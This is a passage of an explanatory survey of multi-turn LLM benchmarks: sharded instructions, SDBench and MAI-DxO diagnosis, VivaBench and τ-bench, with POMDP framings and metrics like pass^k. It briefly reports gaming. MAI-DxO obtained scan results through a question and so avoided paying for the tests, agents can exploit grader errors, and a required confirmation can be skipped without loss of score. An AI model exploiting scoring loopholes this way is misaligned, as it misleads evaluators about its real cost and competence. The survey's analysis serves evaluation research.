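To get the 39%, they divide each model's SHARDED score on a task by its FULL score, then average these ratios over the tasks and the models. For GPT-4.1, the calculation looks like this:

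| Task | FULL | SHARDED | SHARDED ÷ FULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 | 75% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 49% |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 62.9 | 66% |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 28.6 | 52% |
| Maths | 91.7 | 70.7 | 77% |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 13.3 | 50% |
| Average | 76.2 | 49.0 | 62% |

The average ratio across all 15 models is 61%, which gives the 39% drop. Because this method averages ratios, a fall from 26 to 13 on summaries counts as much as a fall from 96 to 48 on Python would.

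The paper gives no calculation for the 90 and 65, and its published scores don't reproduce them. Averaging the raw scores over the models and then over the six tasks gives about 66 for FULL and 39 for SHARDED. The 25-point difference is therefore roughly right, but 90 and 65 are too high to be the averages. They are closer to what the strongest models score on the four tasks graded pass or fail, where GPT-4.1, for example, averages 94 and 63. The 39% drop is the safer figure to quote.

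### Aptitude and unreliability

Ten runs of each instruction make it possible to look at the spread of scores as well as their mean. Laban and colleagues define three measures for each instruction and then average them over all instructions:

- Average performance is the mean of the ten scores.
- Aptitude is the 90th percentile, roughly how well the model does when things go well.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th.

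From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell 15%, from about 76 to 65, and unreliability rose 112%, from about 24 to 50. The 10th percentile therefore dropped from about 53 to 15. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less reliable and lost only a little of their ability.

The measures themselves push towards this conclusion on pass-or-fail tasks. Suppose a model solves the house problem in all ten runs when it gets the full text, and in six of ten when it gets shards. Its average falls from 100 to 60, its aptitude stays at 100, and its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. With only two successes in ten, its aptitude would still be 100. The result does show that most of the instructions stay within the models' reach over several turns. But a lower success rate would have raised unreliability on these tasks anyway, so the 112% is not really a separate finding. (Another measure,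 pass^k, asks how often an agent succeeds in all of k attempts.)

The temperature experiment is better evidence of instability. Setting GPT-4o's temperature to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in the FULL condition. In the SHARDED condition, unreliability fell only from 41 to about 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Small differences in an early reply can apparently change how the rest of the conversation goes.

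Splitting an instruction over just two turns made GPT-4o less reliable. In a test on 31 instructions that each had eight shards, Laban and colleagues merged the shards into fewer, longer messages. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight.

### What an ideal agent would do

When the task is modelled as a POMDP, the hidden state consists of the user's full request and a record of what the user has revealed so far. The reward is the score of the best answer. After the third shard of the house problem, the agent knows that Josh has spent $130,000, but it should still consider many profits possible.

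This POMDP is unusually easy. In the tiger problem, listening carries a penalty and opening the wrong door carries a much larger one. Here the user provides a new shard on almost every turn, whatever the agent does, and wrong answers carry no penalty. The agent's own guesses also provide no evidence about what the user wants. An agent could therefore answer afresh after each message, using only what the user has said so far, and by the last turn it would have the same belief as in CONCAT. It should score at least as well, because a correct early guess also counts. The gap between CONCAT and SHARDED thus mostly reflects how badly models combine the information they receive, and has little to do with how well they seek it.

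In their main experiment, Laban and colleagues didn't tell the models that more information was coming. This gave the models good reason to answer early, but it doesn't explain why they failed to correct their answers later. When the researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions warning that the user might leave things out and that it could ask questions, its average score over four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

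### Why the models don't recover

In one conversation, the user asked Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries before giving any details. The model invented four pastries, including a chocolate croissant, and calculated their calories. The user then said that Andrew had made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. The model added these to its invented list, revised the made-up entries as the user gave more facts, and finally answered 45,000 calories, which counts only the muffins. The correct total is 85,000.

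Laban and colleagues find several signs of the same trouble across their data:

- **Early answers.** On Python and maths, conversations in which the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns averaged 30.9. Those in which it came in the last fifth averaged 64.4.
- **Reliance on old answers.** Answers grow as the conversation goes on, because models patch earlier attempts instead of dropping the wrong assumptions in them. Even fully correct Python programs were 27% longer in SHARDED than in FULL.
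- **Neglect of the middle.** In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and 8% to documents from the second.
- **Long replies.** On five of the six tasks, conversations with longer replies scored lower, perhaps because long replies contain more assumptions.

These are correlations. A model might, for example, hold back its first answer more often on problems it finds easier.

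The reminder conditions are more informative. Laban and colleagues tried them with two models on the four pass-or-fail tasks:

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

The last message in RECAP contains everything that CONCAT does, and also tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong. If forgotten shards were the only problem, this message should have lifted GPT-4o to at least 90.9. It reached 76.6, so something about the preceding conversation must still have interfered. This supports Laban and colleagues' advice that when a conversation goes wrong, users should ask the model to collect all the requirements and take the result to a new conversation.

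*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes the failure as keeping an interpretation that the evidence has ruled out. A model can receive the right evidence and acknowledge it, yet still base its answer on that interpretation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's own earlier replies lower its score in SHARDED conversations. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Filler of the same length as the original replies worked equally well on a smaller sample, so the improvement wasn't just due to a shorter history. But the gain is only about a seventh of the average gap between FULL and SHARDED in their data, so scattering the request over several messages seems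 to be a problem in itself, even without the model's wrong guesses.

The effect also varied widely around the average. Removing the old replies raised scores on tool calls by 0.223 but lowered them on Python by 0.133, presumably because earlier drafts of a program contain work worth keeping. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals probably happened by chance, because rerunning failed tasks usually produces a few successes.

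### Does the drop persist in newer models?

Newer models still lose accuracy when an instruction is given over several turns, though less than before. Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The average loss was 33%, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the 33% as a comparison with CONCAT, while the 39% is a comparison with FULL. Measured against CONCAT, the original loss was roughly 36%.

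Li and colleagues ran the same six tasks in 2026. They counted only the final answer, so a lucky early guess earned nothing.

| Model | Average loss from FULL to SHARDED, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The two strongest recent models had the smallest drops, but these were still substantial. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment and 19 in this one, so the size of the drop depends on the set-up as well as the model. Stronger models have come out since, and we can't tell from these results how they would do.

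Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, extended the method to questions that require facts from several documents. They simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, again including GPT-5.6 Luna. Without documents to search, answer quality fell by 17% when the question arrived in pieces. With a search tool, it fell by 11.7% if the harness searched for everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% if it searched only for the latest message. Unreliability rose by 47%, much less than the 112% in the original study.

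It is less certain how far these results carry over to real conversations, because a language model plays the user throughout. Laban and colleagues think their figures are underestimates, since real users misunderstand things, change their minds or give up. On the other hand, few people would spread a short maths problem over five messages, although they do often leave things out. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, which Laban and colleagues cite, people who had to pass on complete instructions through a chat window did so in full only 34% of the time. Laban and colleagues also tested only English text and tasks with a definite way to score the answer, so their results don't show whether the same thing happens in, say, creative writing.

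### Remedies

The reminders in RECAP and SNOWBALL are hard to use in practice. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MT-OSC* that RECAP requires knowing which message will be the user's last, and that SNOWBALL's messages keep getting longer. In their method, a second model condenses every four exchanges into one short exchange in the background. A simple rule prevents this when the conversation looks too dense to shorten safely.

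With Llama-3.3-70B, the method cut the average history on the maths problems from 1,260 tokens to 354, and accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.8%. Accuracy on tool calls rose from 81.1% to 86.8%. On database queries it rose by 2.5 points even though the history barely changed, from 105 tokens to 104, so differences of that size may well be noise. Over all ten datasets, the change in performance was not statistically significant. The method looks useful for saving tokens, but there is little evidence that it solves the problem.

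Retraining the model has worked better. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first train a model on example conversations in which it holds off answering, or asks for a missing detail, until it has enough information. They then use one copy of the model to teach another. The first copy receives all the shards in a single message, while the second receives them over several turns, with its own replies in between. Training adjusts the second copy so that, at the last turn, it gives each possible next token about the same probability as the first copy does.

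They tried this on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On maths, the trained models reached 92–100% of the original models' single-message score. With a little further training, the method also recovered most of the loss on database queries and tool calls. Since no stronger model supplied the answers, the models must already have had the ability. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the drop is a breakdown in interaction rather than a lack of capability. Their remedy is a go-between that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions.

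Chen and colleagues train and test with the same kind of simulated user, who eventually gives the missing details whether or not the model asks. In the house problem, asking "What happened to the value of the house?" may get the fourth shard a turn or two earlier, but replying "Go on" would also get it. A model could therefore do very well on this benchmark without learning which question to ask, but a real customer or patient may never mention the decisive fact unless asked.

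## Medical diagnosis when each question and test has a cost

A doctor often has to uncover facts that the patient wouldn't volunteer, and some ways of doing so are expensive. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) to test this. It turns 304 consecutive diagnostic challenges, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025, into episodes that each open with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs haven't helped. The agent can ask about her history or examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the episode.

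A language model called the Gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) has the full case file, including the final diagnosis, and answers the agent's requests. Physicians wrote its rules, which require it to disclose only what a clinician could learn from each question or test, and to refuse to interpret results or answer vague requests. For example, the agent has to order a blood count by name, because "blood work" isn't specific enough.

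Nori and colleagues don't write out a POMDP, but its parts are easy to identify:

| Part of the POMDP | In SDBench |
|---|---|
| State | The disease, all the patient's findings, and a record of what the agent has asked, ordered and learned |
| Action | Questions, test orders or a final diagnosis |
| Transition | Only the record changes; the disease stays as it was |
| Observation | The Gatekeeper's reply |
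| Reward | Whether the diagnosis is right, with the cost of visits and tests scored separately |

As in the tiger problem, gathering information does not change the hidden fact, which here is the patient's illness. This simplifies real medicine, where a patient can get worse while waiting for a result.

The tiger problem also measures the penalty for listening and the reward for opening the right door in the same units, so it has a best policy. SDBench scores accuracy and cost separately, with no rule for combining them. One agent is better than another if it is both more accurate and cheaper. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much a correct diagnosis is worth.

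### What doctors and models scored

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, and had them question the same Gatekeeper through a chat window. On average the physicians spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. These are the results from 2025:

| Agent | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
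| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO, a Microsoft harness running here on o3, has one model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, which is roughly a belief state in words. The second picks tests that would best separate those diagnoses, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to tests that are poor value, and the fifth checks the output for mistakes.

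Without a budget, the harness raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. For o3, the 3.3-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the drop in cost was. So o3 apparently already knew enough medicine, and the panel mostly helped it choose tests.

Going from the budgeted version of MAI-DxO to the combined panels adds 5.6 points of accuracy and $4,788 per case, or about $85,500 per additional correct diagnosis. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 costs about $17,400 per additional correct diagnosis. A hospital that values a correct diagnosis at $50,000 should therefore choose o3 over GPT-4o, but if it has MAI-DxO, it should use the budgeted version rather than the combined panels.

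MAI-DxO also has a variant called Instant Answer, which diagnoses from the opening summary alone. This is a single-step evaluation with most of the input missing. Its score is a baseline for judging how much the agent gains from asking questions and ordering tests. A high score would suggest that the summary reveals too much about the diagnosis or that the model has memorized the published case. The next variant up can ask questions but can't order tests.

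Nori and colleagues hid the 56 most recent cases from their developers until the design was final, to guard against memorization. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. The physicians attempted only these 56 cases, whereas the figures for AI systems cover all 304. This difference doesn't explain the physicians' low score, because the AI systems tended to do better on the 56.

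### A question about hand sanitizer

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan, an EEG and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In its first round, the MAI-DxO panel considered that the patient might have been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols then confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

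The panel could have good reason to ask about hand sanitizer first even if it thought another cause was more likely. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) analyses a simplified search in which exactly one explanation is true and each explanation has a test that shows whether it is true. The policy with the lowest average cost tests the explanations in descending order of probability divided by cost. Suppose antibiotic poisoning has a probability of 0.8 and takes $2,000 of tests to confirm, while sanitizer has a probability of 0.2 and takes $100. Starting with the antibiotics costs $2,000 + 0.2 × $100 = $2,020 on average. Starting with the sanitizer costs $100 + 0.8 × $2,000 = $1,700 on average, even though that test usually comes back negative.

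SDBench's prices strongly favour asking questions before ordering tests. A visit costs $300 however many questions the agent asks, and it ends when the agent orders a test. This creates a loophole, as a transcript published by Nori and colleagues shows. MAI-DxO asked a 63-year-old woman whether she had had any scans in the past few months, and the Gatekeeper replied with detailed findings from CT scans of her chest and abdomen and an MRI. Because this counted as a question, MAI-DxO avoided the charge for ordering those scans.

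In the main experiments, the agents could ask several questions or order several tests at a time. Nori and colleagues also ran MAI-DxO on the 56 hidden cases with one request per turn. Accuracy stayed at 83.9%, but the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991, presumably because a result sometimes made the next test unnecessary. They kept the batches because real clinics order tests together to spare patients discomfort and waiting. The physicians made their requests one at a time, so the cost comparison, if anything, favours the physicians.

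### Results for tests that nobody ran

A published case contains only the tests that the original doctors ordered and the authors chose to report. In early trials, physicians and models often requested information that the case did not include, and the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available". Nori and colleagues found that this reply revealed which requests did not lead to the diagnosis and discouraged other reasonable lines of investigation.

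Bayes' rule shows how much a missing result can reveal. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and that a certain scan appears in 90% of published cases of the first and 30% of published cases of the second. If the agent orders the scan and gets "Not Available", the probability of the first disease drops from 0.5 to

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.125.

The agent has learned a great deal from a scan that never took place, but it would learn nothing this way from a real patient.

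Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper generate a realistic result whenever the file had none, without marking it as invented. Physicians then reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, for leaks and other problems. They flagged eight and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

The invented results have a subtler problem. The Gatekeeper knows the diagnosis when it writes them, so they may fit the disease more neatly than a real patient's results, which can lack some of the typical signs. The 63-year-old woman had Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues. The panel ordered X-rays of her legs, noting that patients with the disease typically have dense bone on both sides. The Gatekeeper invented X-rays that showed exactly this, and a biopsy with typical features of the disease. A real gene test from the file also supported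 the diagnosis, so the panel may well have reached it without the invented results. Reviewers looking for leaks would have little reason to flag a result for being too typical.

*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) handles missing results differently, returning a normal value for standard laboratory tests and "not available" for other investigations. The "not available" response is meant to prevent leaks, though Nori and colleagues abandoned it because of leaks. Both concerns are valid, because a refusal reveals what the original doctors did, and an invented result can reveal information held by the model that generated it. A default normal value will sometimes be wrong for a patient whose disease would have changed the result.

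*DynamicDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis from video, also returns "not available". *Safe to Stop?* (2026) uses the records of 1,834 emergency patients with abdominal pain, and charges the agent the full price of a test even when the record has no result. This deters agents from ordering tests just to see which ones have results, but a missing result is still informative. The paper describes its environment as a retrospective benchmark built from logs, not a simulator of what would have happened under other testing decisions.

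*ActiveMedAgent* (2026) has its agent choose from a fixed hierarchy of kinds of evidence, on the grounds that SDBench's open-ended requests are harder to audit clinically. A fixed menu makes it easier to see why the agent chose a test. But the agent no longer has to think of the test itself, and a standard menu would leave out unusual questions, such as one about hand sanitizer.

### Grading the diagnosis and pricing the tests

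Two doctors can describe the same illness in different words, so SDBench needs a grader that can recognise synonyms. Nori and colleagues used o3 as the Judge to score diagnoses on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least 4, meaning the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

In-house physicians independently graded 56 diagnoses from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and 56 from the human participants. Their agreement with the Judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 for the first set and 0.87 for the second. They disagreed with the Judge on only five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those they thought it too strict. Each disagreement lowers kappa more when nearly every diagnosis is right, because two graders would then usually agree by chance. The Judge therefore seems good enough for comparing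 agents whose scores differ by 30 points, though perhaps not by two. Training an agent on such verdicts, as *CDPR* (2026) does with a model that grades answers "Correct" or "Wrong", is riskier because the agent can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

To price each test, Nori and colleagues used a language model to translate the order into standard US billing codes, then matched the codes to one large health system's 2023 price list. This worked for over 98% of tests. *GraphDx* (2026) uses a rougher method, in which a language model plays a billing expert and estimates every price. Neither method accounts for pain, risk or delay. SDBench treats a biopsy and a scan as equal if they have the same price, though most patients would prefer the scan.

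Nori and colleagues call their prices first-order approximations and argue that comparisons between agents are still fair because every agent faces the same prices. This is mostly right, but a different price list could change the ranking of two agents that favour different tests. *Pandora's Regret* addresses this problem by averaging over a range of plausible prices.

### Patients who are all ill, and doctors without books

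Every patient in SDBench has a serious condition, usually one unusual enough to be worth publishing. Because the benchmark includes no healthy patients, Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. In POMDP terms, the starting belief is wrong for ordinary practice. Suppose a test detects 95% of cases of a rare disease and wrongly flags 5% of people without it. If 30% of the patients who take it have the disease, a positive result means an 89% chance of having it. If only one in 1,000 has it, the chance is about 2%. An agent that committed to the rare diagnosis after one positive test would do well in the benchmark but very badly in a general clinic.

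The physicians' score came from 21 generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues also barred them from using search engines and other outside sources, because the published answers are online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that such artificial conditions remove the complexity of real practice.

An updated study in *Science* in October 2026 partly addresses this. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians got 22% of the complex cases right without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO got 83%. References closed about a quarter of the gap. A version of MAI-DxO designed to save money scored 81%. Microsoft also added more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, so its lead doesn't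 depend on rare diseases. The study still compares MAI-DxO with individual physicians rather than teams of specialists.

### How much accuracy models lose by having to ask

SDBench never shows the models the whole case at once, so it can't measure how much worse they do when they have to ask for information. VivaBench can, because Chiu and colleagues also gave each model the complete information and asked for a diagnosis. They describe diagnosis as a POMDP and model their test on the oral examinations that medical students take. The benchmark is built from published case reports, 990 of which passed physicians' review (the abstract gives a total of 1,152). The agent questions and examines the patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders tests, and then gives a final diagnosis.

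| Model | After questions and examination | After tests | With full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10% | 16% | 60% |

The table counts only each model's top choice, but a large gap remains when models are allowed five guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores 48% after tests and 86% with full information. It leads in both settings, though the order below it changes. Grok 3 Mini comes last when it has to gather information through questions and tests, but with full information it almost matches DeepSeek-R1 and easily beats Qwen 3. Full-information scores alone would therefore lead a tester to choose Grok 3 Mini over Qwen 3, even though it does worse when it has to gather the information itself.

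In the split-instruction tests, models received every fact but combined them badly. In VivaBench, a model may also never obtain the decisive finding. One could separate these two causes by giving a model, in a single prompt, only the information it had collected. Some of the gap may have other causes. The software that matches requests to the case file can miss a valid request, and the full text may lead a model to recall a case report from its training data, as Chiu and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran each model only once.

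A language model sorted the failures by cause, attributing 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to settling on a diagnosis too early, 90 to inadequate investigations and 9 to coding errors. These counts are rough, but other results are consistent with them. Models generally asked relevant questions but missed much of the important information. After seeing test results, they also became more confident in the diagnoses they kept, whether or not those diagnoses were right. In the tiger game, this would be like becoming surer of the left door after every sound, regardless of where it came from.

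*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) directly scores a model's decision to stop asking for information. It reveals a psychiatric case section by section and compares when the model commits to a diagnosis with the earliest point at which psychiatrists thought there was enough information. Any request for clarification reveals the next section, whatever the model asked for, so this does not test the model's choice of questions.

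### Early and late in a case

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, to find which stages of a case models handle worst. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each case proceeds from differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms) through testing to a final diagnosis and treatment. The models failed most often on differential diagnosis. HealthDay (2026) reports that every model failed more than 80% of the time at this stage, compared with less than 40% for final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on single answers too early, when clinicians would keep several possibilities open.

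The scoring exaggerates the gap between differential and final diagnosis. The model must select all the correct options, and one omission or wrong choice counts as a failure. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, it gets the whole question right only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of the time. A final diagnosis presumably offers fewer chances for error. On the paper's measure of accuracy, differential diagnosis trails final diagnosis by about 21 points, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one. The team also turned off optional reasoning settings, which probably hurt the newer models.

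Every model in this study got the same information in the same order, so the models didn't choose what to find out. The study therefore tested reasoning from incomplete evidence, which an agent needs to ask good questions, but not how well the models choose questions.

A study of OpenAI's o1 in *Science*, also from April 2026, found that the model matched or beat doctors at diagnosing real patients from a Boston emergency department. The researchers graded the diagnoses at three moments between arrival and admission, according to *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026). *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) suggests that the model could be most useful as a second opinion early on, when information is limited. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rao and colleagues, who didn't compare their models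 with doctors. Doctors also do worse with less information, so a model could be at its weakest early in a case and still be ahead of the physician.

### Newer models and real clinics

Some newer systems do well even when they have to ask for information. Satalkin (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran 150 synthetic primary-care consultations in Polish. The leading diagnosis of a clinical system called Doctorina matched the reference in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for eight physicians. Its investigations also scored higher, at 89.4 against 66.9. Among general-purpose models, Kimi K3 came a close second on diagnosis, and Claude Opus 5 was slightly ahead of Doctorina on managing the patient's care. As with SDBench, the patients were simulated and may not have answered as real patients would.

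In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's AMIE took histories by text chat from 100 adult patients up to five days before their urgent-care appointments. The eventual diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possibilities in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%. AMIE asked questions but ordered no tests. Every patient used it, so we can't tell from the study whether they fared better than they would have without it.

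In African primary care, clinicians have used a language model to comment on their assessments. The clinician gathers the evidence, and the model can help by flagging what is missing. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers judged that 83% of the model's outputs covered the alternatives well and that 1.6% had major gaps or misleading information. In one of the bad cases, a 28-year-old woman had pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and the model did not suggest a pregnancy test.

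No one has yet tested MAI-DxO in a hospital. Microsoft plans to do so with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers will start there with triage in emergency waiting rooms, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Patients will answer the system's questions themselves, and the researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

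## Customer service with a simulated user

A customer-service agent's actions change the records it works on, sometimes permanently, whereas nothing the agent did in SDBench could change the patient's disease. If it exchanges the wrong item, the shop may not allow a second exchange. The agent also has to find out what the customer wants, and the customer may not mention the deciding preference until the agent explains the options. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is built around these difficulties, and a computer can score it without a human or model judge. Sierra, the company behind the test, sells customer-service agents and has since extended it twice.

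### τ-bench as a POMDP

τ-bench has two domains. The retail domain has 115 tasks set in an invented online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline domain has 50 tasks, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and more complicated rules. In each task the agent gets a written policy and tools that read or change a database. GPT-4 plays the customer, following a private instruction that the agent never sees.

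Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, write the tasks out as a POMDP:

| Part of the POMDP | In τ-bench |
|---|---|
| State | The database, plus the user's instruction and the conversation so far |
| Action | A tool call or a message to the user |
| Transition | Fixed by the program for a tool call; random for a message |
| Observation | The tool's output or error, or the user's next message |
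| Reward | 1 or 0 when the conversation ends |

Each tool is a Python function, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result. When the agent sends a message, it is added to the conversation and the language model that plays the customer samples a reply, which can differ from run to run. The agent can look up most of the database exactly, but it learns about the customer only from what the simulated customer writes.

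Looking things up and asking questions don't reduce the reward, although each conversation is limited to 30 agent actions. Unlike in the tiger problem or SDBench, the best policy is therefore usually to find out everything relevant before changing the database. One customer, Yusuf Rossi, opens by saying he wants to make "a couple of exchanges" on an order. The shop's rules allow one exchange per order and require the agent to collect all the items first. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 experiments, exchanged his keyboard as soon as he described the one he wanted. When he then brought up his thermostat, the second exchange was rejected.

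### Mei Davis's water bottle

Another customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for their cheapest versions. According to her private instruction, if she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

All three items are in one delivered order, and the policy allows a return or an exchange on that order, but not both. Returning the bottle gets her $54.04. Exchanging the bed and the chair would save her $41.64, with $14.18 from the bed and $27.46 from the chair. The agent should therefore tell her both totals and return the bottle.

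Mishra and colleagues print a full run of this task. Mei asks for the return and for "cheaper" versions of the other two items. The agent finds her account from her name and postcode, reads the order, lists the plan, and asks her to confirm both the plan and the card for refunds. She agrees and asks how much the exchanges would save. The agent looks up both products, quotes $14.18 and $27.46, and asks whether to proceed. She agrees to everything. The agent processes the return, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", and then tries the exchange. The tool rejects it because the order no longer counts as delivered. The agent suggests human support, but Mei declines and ends the conversation.

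The reward is the product of two checks, each worth 1 or 0:

r = r_action × r_output

The first check compares the final database with the one permitted outcome. The second searches the agent's replies for required facts, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The refused exchange changed nothing, so the final database is correct and the run passes the first check. But the agent never stated the refund or added up the two savings, so neither string appears in its replies and the run scores 0 under these rules.

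Mishra and colleagues count the attempted exchange as a policy violation, though it left no trace in the database. The agent was lucky to try the return first, because in the reverse order the exchange would have gone through and the return would have failed, leaving Mei $12.40 worse off. Its more basic mistake was not telling her that she had to choose, so it never learned which option she preferred.

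The two checks are fast and don't depend on a grader's opinion, but they can miss mistakes. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without asking for the confirmation the policy requires and still score 1. When the policy forbids a request, the right final database is often the unchanged one, which an agent could also produce by doing nothing. The first check also works only if each task has exactly one acceptable outcome. To achieve this, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, studied the tasks it rarely or never solved, and reworded ambiguous instructions. This requirement excludes customers who would be equally happy with either of two solutions, though such customers are surely common in real shops.

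### Succeeding every time

A shop that handles thousands of returns needs an agent that gets the same request right each time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k, a common measure for programming, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It makes sense when a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works, but a customer can't choose the best of several conversations, because a failed one may already have ruined their order.

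Suppose a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

When 6 of 8 trials succeed, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four trials contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Only two trials failed, so every set of four includes at least one success and pass@4 is 1.

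| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

The counting formula is unbiased, unlike simply raising 0.75 to the fourth power, which gives 0.32. The 0.75 is itself an estimate from eight trials, and raising such estimates to the fourth power gives too high an answer on average.

Pass^k also depends on how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents both have a pass^1 of 0.5. If the first has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its pass^4 is about 0.06. If the second always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, its pass^4 is 0.5. A developer might trust the second agent with the kinds of request it can handle and send the rest to a person, whereas the first needs supervision on every task.

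In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61% on retail and a pass^8 of just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

Agents can also rank differently on pass^k than on pass^1. Mishra and colleagues built a harness that gives GPT-4o reminders of the customer's earlier requests, the relevant policy rules and a few suggested tools. On retail, the ordinary agent had a slightly higher pass^1, 60.5% against 58.3%. But the agent with the harness solved 43 of the 115 tasks in all five attempts, compared with 30 for the ordinary one. On airline, it solved 15 of the 50 tasks every time, compared with 10. None of the three aids alone raised the number of airline tasks solved every time, so the agent seems to need them together.

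### What went wrong in 2024

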